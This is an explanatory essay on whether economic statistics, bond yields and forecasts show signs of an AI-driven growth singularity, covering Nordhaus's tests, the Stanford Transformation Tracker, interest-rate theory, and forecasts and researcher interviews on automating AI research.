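William Nordhaus used American statistics to test whether a singularity was approaching, first in a draft of January 2017 and then in the final article, published in 2021. In the article's introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near, but adds that the tests "can give early warning signs of its occurrence". He revised the productivity spreadsheets released with the article (Nordhaus, 2021) in 2019 but last changed the capital stock spreadsheet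 in June 2014, so his results describe the economy years before ChatGPT.

Cheaper computing speeds up total growth only if people spend a rising share of their money on it. Nordhaus first compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption, with data going back to 1929, and found that the share of spending fell slightly in the categories whose prices fell fastest. This shift lowered total consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a negligible amount. Information technology's share of spending, however, rose as its prices fell.

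### Six tests of production

The other tests concern production, where Nordhaus's growth model allows a singularity.

| Quantity | Why it should be high or rising | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Machines can do without workers only if it is above one | Close to one, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Better machines help make more machines | No acceleration |
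| Capital share | Machines earn more of the income | Slow rise, to 80% around 2100 |
| Capital-output ratio | Capital piles up faster than output grows | Slight fall |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Computers and software crowd out other equipment | Slow rise, with 80% over a century away |
| Productivity growth missing from official figures | Statisticians fail to keep up with new technology | No sign of it |

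The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most in Nordhaus's model, but it is hard to estimate. If capital's share of income rises while each worker gets more capital, the elasticity appears to be above one. But the share could also rise because new technology favoured capital. If Nordhaus assumes that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, his estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08, which permits a singularity in his model. If he allows for a steady bias, the estimate falls to 0.66, which rules one out. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay on inequality, reports that most estimates are well below one. It also discusses an argument by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that AI will make it easier to replace labour with capital. If they are right, past estimates are a poor guide to the future elasticity.

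Growth in American total factor productivity accelerated from the late nineteenth century until the 1950s, then slowed, and has been low since 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. A new acceleration would be the most direct evidence in the table, but it would not show that AI was the cause, and it could fade, as the earlier one did after more than half a century.

The capital-output ratio, which is the amount of capital divided by a year's output, fell by 0.2% a year for all private capital between 2000 and 2012. The stock of software and computers grew faster than output, but it was too small a part of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

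Information capital, which consists of information equipment and intellectual property, rose from about 9% of private capital in 1990 to about 10% in 2012. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, grew from 4.6% to 6.4%, and software alone grew from 0.7% to 1.6%. Computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% because their prices dropped faster than firms added equipment.

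For his last test, Nordhaus looked for progress that official figures might miss. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians believed, an airline that bought them would seem to get more flights out of the same inputs, so its measured productivity would grow faster. He checked data on dozens of industries from 1987 to 2014. Productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by almost 8% a year, but productivity growth showed no general acceleration in the industries that use those products.

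### How Nordhaus arrived at 2100

Nordhaus fitted a trend to the capital share of the whole economy and found that it had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the share passes 80%. The share was about 40% in 2015, so at that rate it would reach 80% in 85 years, in 2100. He allows 20 years either way, depending on which years he uses to fit the trend. That range seems narrow, because the share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would take some 200 years to reach 80%.

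A bigger weakness is that the 2100 date assumes the capital share will keep rising at its 2000 to 2015 pace, a trend that a singularity would break. In Nordhaus's model, growth in effective capital per worker speeds up as the singularity approaches, and this drives up the capital share. If the yearly rise in the share doubled every decade, the share would reach 80% around 2047.

His measure of capital income also includes everything except employees' pay. It covers mineral royalties, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and the earnings of the self-employed. If a programmer earning $100,000 becomes self-employed and earns the same amount, the measured capital share rises even though no machine has replaced her. The recent boom in one-person firms could have this effect. Nordhaus notes that some analysts attribute much of the rise in the capital share to mismeasurement or housing.

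### The Transformation Tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of regularly updated AI Economic Indicators. They include the Transformation Tracker, which revises Nordhaus's list. The lab defines "transformation" as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but vastly faster. The tracker focuses on economic results and leaves out earlier but more speculative signals.

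In *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the lab explains that it keeps three of Nordhaus's six quantities, namely productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the other three:

- The elasticity of substitution, because timely and consistent estimates are difficult to maintain and interpret.
- Productivity growth that official figures miss, because nobody publishes regular estimates. The lab plans to add this later through its GDP-B project, which tries to value goods that people get for free.
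- The capital-output ratio, because a singularity might lower it.

The lab thinks some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much, which would push up the ratio of capital to output. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, which would push the ratio down. In the earlier numerical example of Nordhaus's model, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25 over the seven years when each machine's output doubles.

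Nordhaus expected the opposite because official statisticians try to adjust for quality, so that a machine twice as good counts as two machines. With that adjustment, the ratio in the example would rise while people still did much of the work, then stay at 2.5. The ratio's direction therefore depends on how far the boom has gone and how well statisticians measure quality, so the lab was right to drop it.

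*Equations of Motion for an Economy*, an April 2026 preprint, treats an upward curve in output per unit of capital as the sign that AI differs from earlier technologies. According to the preprint, electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper without making each dollar of it more productive, and 75 years of postwar American data show no such curve. If new capital became 1% more productive every year, growth would nearly double within about 13 years.

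The Stanford lab adds seven series. Three are the growth of total output, the growth of output per hour of work, and the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds, which should rise if people expect a boom. Two are the growth of total energy use and of electricity generation. The last two are network-adjusted private capital shares. The lab also splits information capital into three series, so the tracker has twelve.

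### Following a dollar down the supply chain

The network-adjusted private capital share of a product is the fraction of its price that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a robot for $1,000. It pays $150 in wages, keeps $250 for its owners and spends $600 on parts. The parts makers pay $200 in wages, keep $200 and spend $200 on metal and power. The mines and power plants pay $80 in wages and keep $120. Capital receives $250 + $200 + $120 = $570 of the $1,000, so the robot's share is 57%.

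For any product, the calculation is

*n* = *k* + *a*₁*n*₁ + *a*₂*n*₂ + …

Here *n* is the product's network-adjusted share and *k* is the fraction of its price that goes directly to the producer's owners. The producer spends a fraction *a*₁ of the price on the first input, whose network-adjusted share is *n*₁, and so on for the other inputs. Industries buy from one another, so economists solve the equations for all of them at once. They use input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others.

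A share of 100% would mean that nobody earned a wage at any stage, from the mine to the factory's accounts department. If the product was itself a machine, such as a robot or a computer, machines would be making machines without paid labour. The lab calls this a full self-replication loop, and it closely matches the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. The measure is hard to game because a company that removed all workers from its own plant but bought parts from labour-intensive suppliers would still have a share well below 100%.

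The capital share of a product has two weaknesses as a measure. Capital income includes profits from market power, so a chip designer could raise the share just by doubling its prices. National accounts also normally treat the purchase of a machine as investment rather than as an input to what the machine later makes, so a product could reach 100% even if people had built all the machines in the factory by hand. To confirm that machines were producing more machines without human labor, one would have to check that the factory's machines had a share of 100% too.

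Input-output tables can also help estimate how fast a closed loop would run. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post, uses American tables to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its own capital if machines did all the work but technology did not otherwise improve. It finds that the economy could double in about a year if production were concentrated in the industries that matter most for replication. This agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, though both estimates assume the full automation that the network-adjusted share is supposed to detect.

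### How the lab rates each series

A series can rise by chance, so the lab compares recent values with what ordinary fluctuations would produce. It does this in five steps:

1. It arranges each series so that a rise points toward transformation. It converts a share *s* into ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 40% to 45%.
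2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how large the departures from the trend are and how long they last.
3. It generates many artificial histories with the same trend and the same kind of departures, and fits a new trend to each. The differences between these trends show how uncertain the original one is.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 as if each trend had gone flat in 2010.
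5. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with the simulated averages. A value at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory" evidence. A value between the 20th and 80th is "neutral", one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild", and anything at or above the 95th is "strong".

The fourth step has a large effect on the results. For example, a share that was 36% in 1997 and rose by 0.3 points a year would reach about 40% in 2010 and 45% in 2026. If the simulated values have a standard deviation of two points around 40%, the 95th percentile is about 43%, and the series scores "strong" even though it is still rising at the same rate. If the lab had extended the trend to 2026 instead, 45% would be in the middle of the range and score "neutral".

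The lab deliberately chose to count a persistent trend as evidence and to require a series that fell before 2019 to recover the lost ground before it scores. One argument for this choice is that Nordhaus's model predicts decades of slow increase in the capital share before growth takes off, which a method that detected only sudden breaks would miss. The drawback is that "strong" means only that a series is unusually high compared with 2010, which can be true even if nothing changed when modern AI arrived.

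### The reading of July 2026

These are the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026:

| Series | Rating | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
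| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively |
| Information equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
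| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | A slight uptick |
| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and research as a share of fixed capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |

Six series were neutral, four mild and two strong, and none was contradictory. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the May reading as seven neutral, three mild and two strong. The difference from July appears to be the interest rate. An earlier version of *Tracking the economic singularity*, from when the lab still called the tool the Takeoff Tracker, described interest rates in the same words as in July but rated them neutral. A series close to the 80th percentile can easily change category from one month to the next, so one extra "mild" rating means very little.

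Some high scores would also occur by luck. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve series were independent, on average 0.6 of them would score strong, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory. The actual counts are two, four and none. Under those assumptions, six or more series would score mild or strong only about 2% of the time. The true probability is higher because the series are not independent. A surge in software spending raises both software's share of software and research spending and the share of fixed capital that software and research make up together. Total output and output per hour also tend to move together. Estimating the true probability would require modelling all twelve series together.

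Long-running trends explain the two strong scores better than luck does. The capital share and the weight of software and research in the capital stock were both rising long before 2019, and the method counts those earlier increases. If the capital share has kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since Nordhaus's data ended in 2015, it is now about 45%. That would look unusual next to 2010, but at the same rate the share would still not reach 80% until around 2100. A "strong" score is therefore compatible with Nordhaus's original conclusion. Economists who prefer Jones and Tonetti's model have even less reason to react to a strong score, because the capital share in that model's baseline barely moves even when growth explodes.

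The share for information equipment, one of the indicators with a mild score, was last this high in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and no explosion in economic growth followed.

The neutral scores for the network-adjusted shares seem more informative. If machines were replacing people throughout the supply chains of physical goods, electronics would be one of the first places to look, but capital's share of electronics prices is flat or falling. The rise in the overall capital share must therefore come mainly from elsewhere, such as housing or profits in other industries. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. He wrote in the tracker's earlier version that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in national data.

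### Energy and electricity

Energy statistics have an advantage over most of the other series because they don't need adjusting for changes in quality. Power companies meter the electricity they generate, and a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy every year.

Electricity generation figures are also sensitive to data centres. American power plants generate roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of that total, so five new ones every year would add about one percentage point to the growth of generation. That increase would be noticeable because American generation hardly grew between the mid-2000s and 2020. The slight uptick the lab reports fits a surge in data-centre construction, although electric cars and hot summers also raise demand.

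If an industrial explosion raised physical output by 20% a year while the energy needed per unit of output fell by 5% a year, total energy use would grow by 14% a year. American energy consumption is growing at about its historical average, which is good evidence that no industrial explosion is under way there. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin in a handful of data centres.

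The lab tracks the electricity that power plants generate, not how much they could generate. Plants take years to build, so a count of those under construction would give earlier warning, but it would be less reliable because companies announce many projects that they never finish.

### Growth that GDP counts early

Data centres can raise GDP well before they make anyone more productive. If American spending on data centres rises by $300 billion in one year and $180 billion of this pays for imported chips, GDP rises by $120 billion, because statisticians subtract imports. That adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth in a $31 trillion economy, whether or not the data centres ever do anything useful. If spending stays at the new level the next year, it adds nothing further to growth.

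Total factor productivity is a useful check because it accounts for the extra capital and labour. If output growth moved to "strong" while total factor productivity stayed neutral, the likely cause would be a construction boom. That would fit the buildout phase described in the Federal Reserve's staff note.

Productivity figures can also understate gains for a while. Companies that adopt AI spend months reorganising and retraining their staff, and national accounts mostly don't count this effort as investment. The companies seem to be using more labour for the same output, so their measured productivity falls. When the changes start to raise output, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. If the figures show no effect in 2026, there may therefore be no gains, or there may be gains that only become visible later, for example in 2028.

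### Growth that GDP misses

In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that official statistics have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that the AI chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips there but has other companies manufacture them, mostly in Taiwan, which makes its income hard to trace. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen to two percentage points by 2028.

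An error of 0.3 points changes none of the conclusions so far, but an error of two points would make true growth of 5% look like 3%. Most of the missing income is probably profit, so the official capital share would also be too low. Correcting the share would raise it, but the rise would come from one company's large earnings, and Nordhaus's test was not meant to find that kind of rise.

A more familiar error is to overlook improvements in quality, which leads statisticians to overestimate inflation and so underestimate growth, as with the price of light. Nordhaus gives the example of a phone's camera, which cost the manufacturer about $20 and took pictures as good as those of a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Yet as of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for the quality of mobile phones. Chatbots raise the same problem, because a subscription may cost the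 same as a year ago but do far more.

Nordhaus argued that such errors are small for the economy as a whole. In 2002, businesses bought 77% of information technology, and when it makes them more efficient, the gain appears in their own output. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. Even if statisticians understated the improvement in those products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound, total growth would be only 0.25 points too low. (His draft gives 0.025, apparently a slip.)

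The weak point in this argument is that it relies on accurate measures of business output. Nordhaus acknowledges that his check works for steel and corn but less well for finance and health care, where nobody measures output accurately. If AI helps a doctor make better diagnoses in the same number of appointments, the accounts may record no gain. A growing share of AI's benefits could go unrecorded in this way.

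GDP can also miss the value of free services, because it values most things at the price people pay. If a couple writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 for an equally good one, GDP is $500 lower until they spend the money on something else. AI could therefore reduce measured output while making people better off. The Stanford lab's overview of its *AI Economic Indicators* lists five questions the lab wants to answer, including whether traditional statistics capture such benefits, but the tracker does not yet include these benefits.

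All of these errors could hide a moderate speed-up, such as a rise in growth from 2% to 4%, but they could hardly hide a singularity. An error that stays the same size every year lowers measured growth without concealing an acceleration, so the error would have to grow. If official growth were 3% while true growth was 20%, statisticians would be missing 17 percentage points of growth every year, and after ten years they would be missing nearly four-fifths of the economy.

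## What markets, forecasters and researchers expect

Official statistics record growth only after it has happened. When investors lend money for ten or thirty years, the interest rate they accept depends partly on how rich they expect to be when they are repaid. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) should therefore rise well before growth does.

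### Why interest rates should rise first

Suppose a nurse who earns $50,000 a year expects to earn $500,000 in ten years. An extra $1,000 would do more for her now than it will then, so she has little reason to save and may want to borrow. If most people expected the same, lenders would be scarce, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to save. In the simplest version,

*r* = ρ + θ × *g*

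Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the consumption growth people expect. Impatience, ρ, is the return they would want for waiting even if their consumption never changed, and θ measures how strongly they dislike consuming much more in some years than in others.

With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists use values of θ from about 0.5 to 5, so 30% growth could mean a real rate anywhere from 16%, which would already be extraordinary, to 151%.

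People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In the formula, an extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to ρ, so a rise in interest rates would not show whether investors feared disaster or expected riches. Chow and colleagues cite studies of individuals that support the link between how long people expect to live and how much they invest in the future. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

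Interest rates are an appealing indicator because they can rise before growth does. If investors expected annual growth of 2% for five years and 20% for the next five, then with the same values of ρ and θ, short-term rates would be 3% at first and 21% later. A ten-year bond bought today would therefore have to yield about 12% a year, five years before growth changed.

Investors are rarely that certain, though. The table shows what the same bond would pay if they thought the boom might not come, in which case growth would stay at 2%.

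| Chance of the boom, in investors' view | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

A 10% chance of the boom adds only 0.6 percentage points to the interest rate, because most of the bond's value comes from the 90% of cases in which no boom occurs. Even if the boom made the bond's payout worthless to its owner, a 10% chance of it within ten years could add only about one point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a singularity, but weak evidence that they rule one out.

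Chow, Halperin and Mazlish introduced the argument in a January 2023 blog post, noting that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. By the same arithmetic as above, a 50% chance of extreme change within 30 years would add at most 2.3 points to a 30-year rate. A rise of that size would be visible, but longer retirements, which make people save more, could offset part of it. The Stanford tracker's July reading showed a somewhat elevated ten-year real rate, which would fit a small chance of a boom but also many mundane explanations.

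Stock prices are harder to interpret than interest rates as a measure of expectations about AI. Shares would be worthless if humanity went extinct, governments might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and that company might not be publicly traded. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. A standard formula values a share at its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is that interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. If *r* = ρ + θ*g*, with ρ at 1% and θ at two, a share is worth 33 times its dividend when growth is 2% but only 9 times when growth is 10%.

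### Has the link held in the past?

Older studies of interest rates and growth had to estimate expected inflation, usually from past inflation, and they found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues mainly use inflation-linked bonds, whose payouts rise with consumer prices, so the bonds' yields (the annual return from buying a bond today and holding it until it matures) measure real interest rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

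They also matched real rates with professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose in every test, by 0.2 to 1 percentage points and by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates. None of the data come from a country that expected growth of 20% or 30%, so using them to predict what would happen in one is a long extrapolation.

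The link should also fail if AI produced new goods that people badly wanted, such as a treatment that added fifty healthy years, because money would remain valuable in a rich future and people would keep saving for it. It would also fail if people cared only about having more than their neighbours, which Keynes described as a relative need, because growth that enriched everybody equally would leave nobody feeling richer.

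Uncertainty can cancel the effect too. Chow and colleagues show that if growth varies unpredictably with variance *v*, the formula becomes

*r* = ρ + θ × *g* − ½ × θ² × *v*

With ρ at 1%, θ at two and expected growth of 4%, the rate would be 9% if growth were certain. If the standard deviation of growth were 20 percentage points, the last term would subtract 8 points, leaving 1%. People who think AI may make them either very rich or very poor will save in case it makes them poor.

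### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) is the most direct test of whether investors react to AI at all. It examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors took each release as news that a boom was closer, the simple formula implies that yields should have risen.

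Bond yields fell instead, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after a model's release. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often receive models early.

Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 random sets of dates. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. They then sorted the releases using the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that looked like good news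 about the speed of progress. For those releases, chance would produce such changes only 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one.

The sample is small, and many of the windows overlap because releases came so close together in 2025. One release date, when GPT-4 and the first Claude appeared, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which also affected bonds. Dropping any single date changes the results little, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. Still, the pattern persisted when newer releases were added. Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and yields fell around those as well.

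The results are reasonably good evidence that investors don't ignore AI. If investors thought it was irrelevant to the wider economy, they would have no reason to pay a different price for a 20-year government bond after a new chatbot came out.

### Why might good news lower rates?

If everyone shared equally in the economy's gains and losses, falling yields would mean that investors had become more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. Using a simple model with this assumption, Andrews and Farboodi find that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, which would eliminate most of the growth Americans are used to. They consider the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations.

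Safe interest rates could stay low even if AI speeds up growth, because the people who buy safe bonds may not expect a share of the gains. Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI automates most work and the benefits go to people who own risky assets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. A worker who expects her pay, and with it her consumption, to halve over ten years expects her consumption to shrink by about 7% a year. If her rate of time preference (ρ) is 1% and her aversion to uneven consumption (θ) is one, the formula r = ρ + θg gives an interest rate of −6%, so she would save even at a loss.

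A related explanation is that AI enriches people who are already wealthy, and they save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. This explanation is less pessimistic about workers, because everyone's consumption could still be rising.

Both explanations depend on shareholders getting richer, so if either were right, share prices should have jumped on the same dates. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more around releases than on random dates. That counts against both explanations, though not decisively, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies in those years and share prices fluctuate so much that a small effect is easy to miss. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides more favourable evidence, since yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners control, and rose around releases of open ones,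 which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them.

A different explanation is that faster growth would bring in more taxes and make the American government less likely to default, so investors would accept a lower yield on its bonds. In that case, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around good releases, but it barely moved.

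Investment demand, by contrast, pushes rates up, because companies that expect AI to be profitable borrow to build data centres. It can't explain why yields fell, but it could explain a future rise, as could heavy government borrowing. A rise of one or two percentage points would therefore be ambiguous. A real ten-year rate of 10%, with no increase in the price of default insurance, would be much harder to explain without a belief in explosive growth or extinction.

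A very large rise in interest rates would be strong evidence that investors expected something extreme, but flat or falling rates would not show that they didn't. In Maresca's model, rates would fall even if investors correctly foresaw 11% growth.

### Forecasts of milestone dates

Asking forecasters for a date avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to infer their expectations from bond prices. The best-known example is Metaculus's question on when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. To qualify, according to Andrews and Farboodi, a single system must pass an adversarial Turing test (a conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine), show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. More than 1,900 people have made forecasts.

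*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast moved 30 years earlier, from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026.

AI researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. In a survey published in 2018, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The median was 2059 when the survey was repeated in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040.

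These dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet check whether the forecasts were accurate, but we can learn from how they have been revised. A careful forecaster should be about as likely to move her next forecast later as earlier, because her current estimate should already include any change she can foresee. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly, or that one very large surprise took several years to absorb. Such a run doesn't imply that today's forecasts are still too late, since the next revision could just as well be towards a later date if people overreact to impressive new models. Individual movements are even weaker evidence, since the Metaculus median moved later around the time of 13 of the 30 major releases.

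The wording of a question also matters a lot. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast has been above 95% since the autumn of 2023. A forecast that high has little room to rise, so it can no longer be used to tell whether progress is speeding up.

Economic milestones attract far fewer forecasters. By June 2026, only 144 people had forecast the year when world output will first exceed its previous peak by 30%, the question closest to explosive growth. A crowd that small doesn't deserve much trust, and because the site's forecasters don't bet money, nobody with better information can profit by correcting them.

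Economists as a group expect human-level AI later than AI researchers do. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a date before 2050 and the median economist a date after 2070, although the answers depended on the wording of the question. In another survey, 64% of European economists said that AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many of them added that they expected a smaller increase. The rest expected no change.

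### Why economists' estimates differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Anton Korinek has published scenarios in which output grows by up to 18% a year, which is more than 200 times Acemoglu's annual figure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the difference as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, Acemoglu's estimate makes the economy 1.23 times its present size after ten years, and Korinek's highest scenario makes it 5.2 times as large.

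Economists' forecasts rest partly on different assumptions about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple path to it. Hard tasks, such as finding out why a patient is coughing, depend heavily on context and lack a clear measure of success, so AI can only imitate what people ordinarily do. He therefore expects AI to affect only about 5% of output in the decade. Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty and that AI will continue to master harder ones.

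If AI affects 5% of output and the total gain is 0.71%, as Acemoglu estimates, it must cut the cost of that work by about 14%. If he is far too cautious on both counts, and AI affects half of all output and halves its cost, total costs fall by a quarter and the same resources produce a third more. Spread over ten years, that adds 2.9 percentage points to annual growth, an enormous change but still far from 18%.

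Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than cheaper tasks. AI Frontiers points to automating innovation. Electricity and computers made economies permanently richer, but growth later returned to its usual rate because only people could do research and ideas became harder to find. AI systems that did the research could remove that limit. The high scenarios also require machines to replace labour almost completely, as in Nordhaus's third case.

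Economists also disagree about delays. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, while estimates from models by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, barely exceed 0.5 points. The OECD's economists give more weight to licensing, liability and regulation, while Goldman Sachs's expect investors to fund whatever earns a return and the rules to adapt. Although the difference matters a great deal to finance ministers, it has little bearing on the question of a singularity because both figures are consistent with ordinary growth.

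The estimates differ partly because they assume different levels of AI capability. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume that AI will match people at almost everything. Acemoglu and Korinek could therefore both be right, since Acemoglu considered the economic effects of 2024 models and Korinek those of much better ones. It would be useful to track how quickly models are improving on the ones Acemoglu considered.

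AI Frontiers suggests ways to find out who is right. If copywriters' wages fell while those of nurses and electricians held up, that would support Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks. If research output began to grow with spending on computing rather than with the number of scientists, the feedback that the high scenarios depend on would be under way. In May 2026 it judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", partly because scientific productivity had not picked up. October's mathematics papers weaken that argument for their own field, but they do little to weaken it for medicine, where drug approvals were taking as long as before.

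### Anthropic's $44 trillion economy

According to Report, Clark's Bangkok lecture cited a forecast from one of Anthropic's internal models that the American economy would reach $44 trillion by 2030 under certain conditions. The forecast assumes that the technology keeps improving. Clark admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish" and said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions.

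The economy would have to grow 9% a year to reach that size in four years, or about 11% a year to reach it by the beginning of 2030. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, it would grow to about $64 trillion in four years, but growth could pass through 9% on the way to that rate.

The published account doesn't say whether the $44 trillion is adjusted for inflation, but the growth it implies would be remarkable for a rich country either way. If the figure is in today's prices, the economy would be 31% larger than with ordinary growth of 2% a year. If it is in 2030 prices and inflation runs at 2%, real growth would be about 7% a year and the economy would be 21% larger than with ordinary growth.

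The $44 trillion figure also comes from a scenario rather than a prediction. Clark did not say how likely Anthropic thinks the conditions are, and the company has a commercial interest in large numbers. The figure is still useful because it has a date and can be checked. If American growth is still near 2% in 2028, the economy would have to grow by about 17% a year in the last two years to reach $44 trillion, and the scenario would fail without something close to a singularity.

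### What would change AI researchers' minds

Researchers who build AI systems see evidence that bond investors and economists don't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

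The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and through personal contacts. People who agree to talk for an hour about intelligence explosions probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline, so it isn't very surprising that 20 of the 25 who took part considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons, and the evidence they said would change their minds, are more informative than the count.

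Most participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects alone. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen objections to AI progress fail one after another. Several participants offered less flattering explanations for this confidence, such as that believers choose to join these companies and that investors reward bold claims.

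Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones, or evidence that would considerably change the researcher's view. Coding came up most often. A professor in China suggested the milestone of writing 10,000 lines of code with no errors, because an AI system that could do this could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build AI. The Redwood researcher's trial, in which agents finished months of software work, suggests that AI has come close to this milestone or passed it, although the agents needed some guidance and "no errors" is a strict standard.

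A researcher at a leading company chose a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tests as a milestone. He thought reaching it might take another five doublings of about four months each, which would put it in the spring of 2027. METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most, so confirming that AI has reached 40 hours will require longer tasks.

Other milestones concerned research itself:

- An AI system trains a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with very little human help, even if it can't do so reliably.
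- AI proposes a new method for the later stages of training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The doctoral student who suggested this expected something of the kind within a year or two.
- AI makes researchers ten times as productive.
- AI gets better at judging research ideas in fields whose papers it has not seen.

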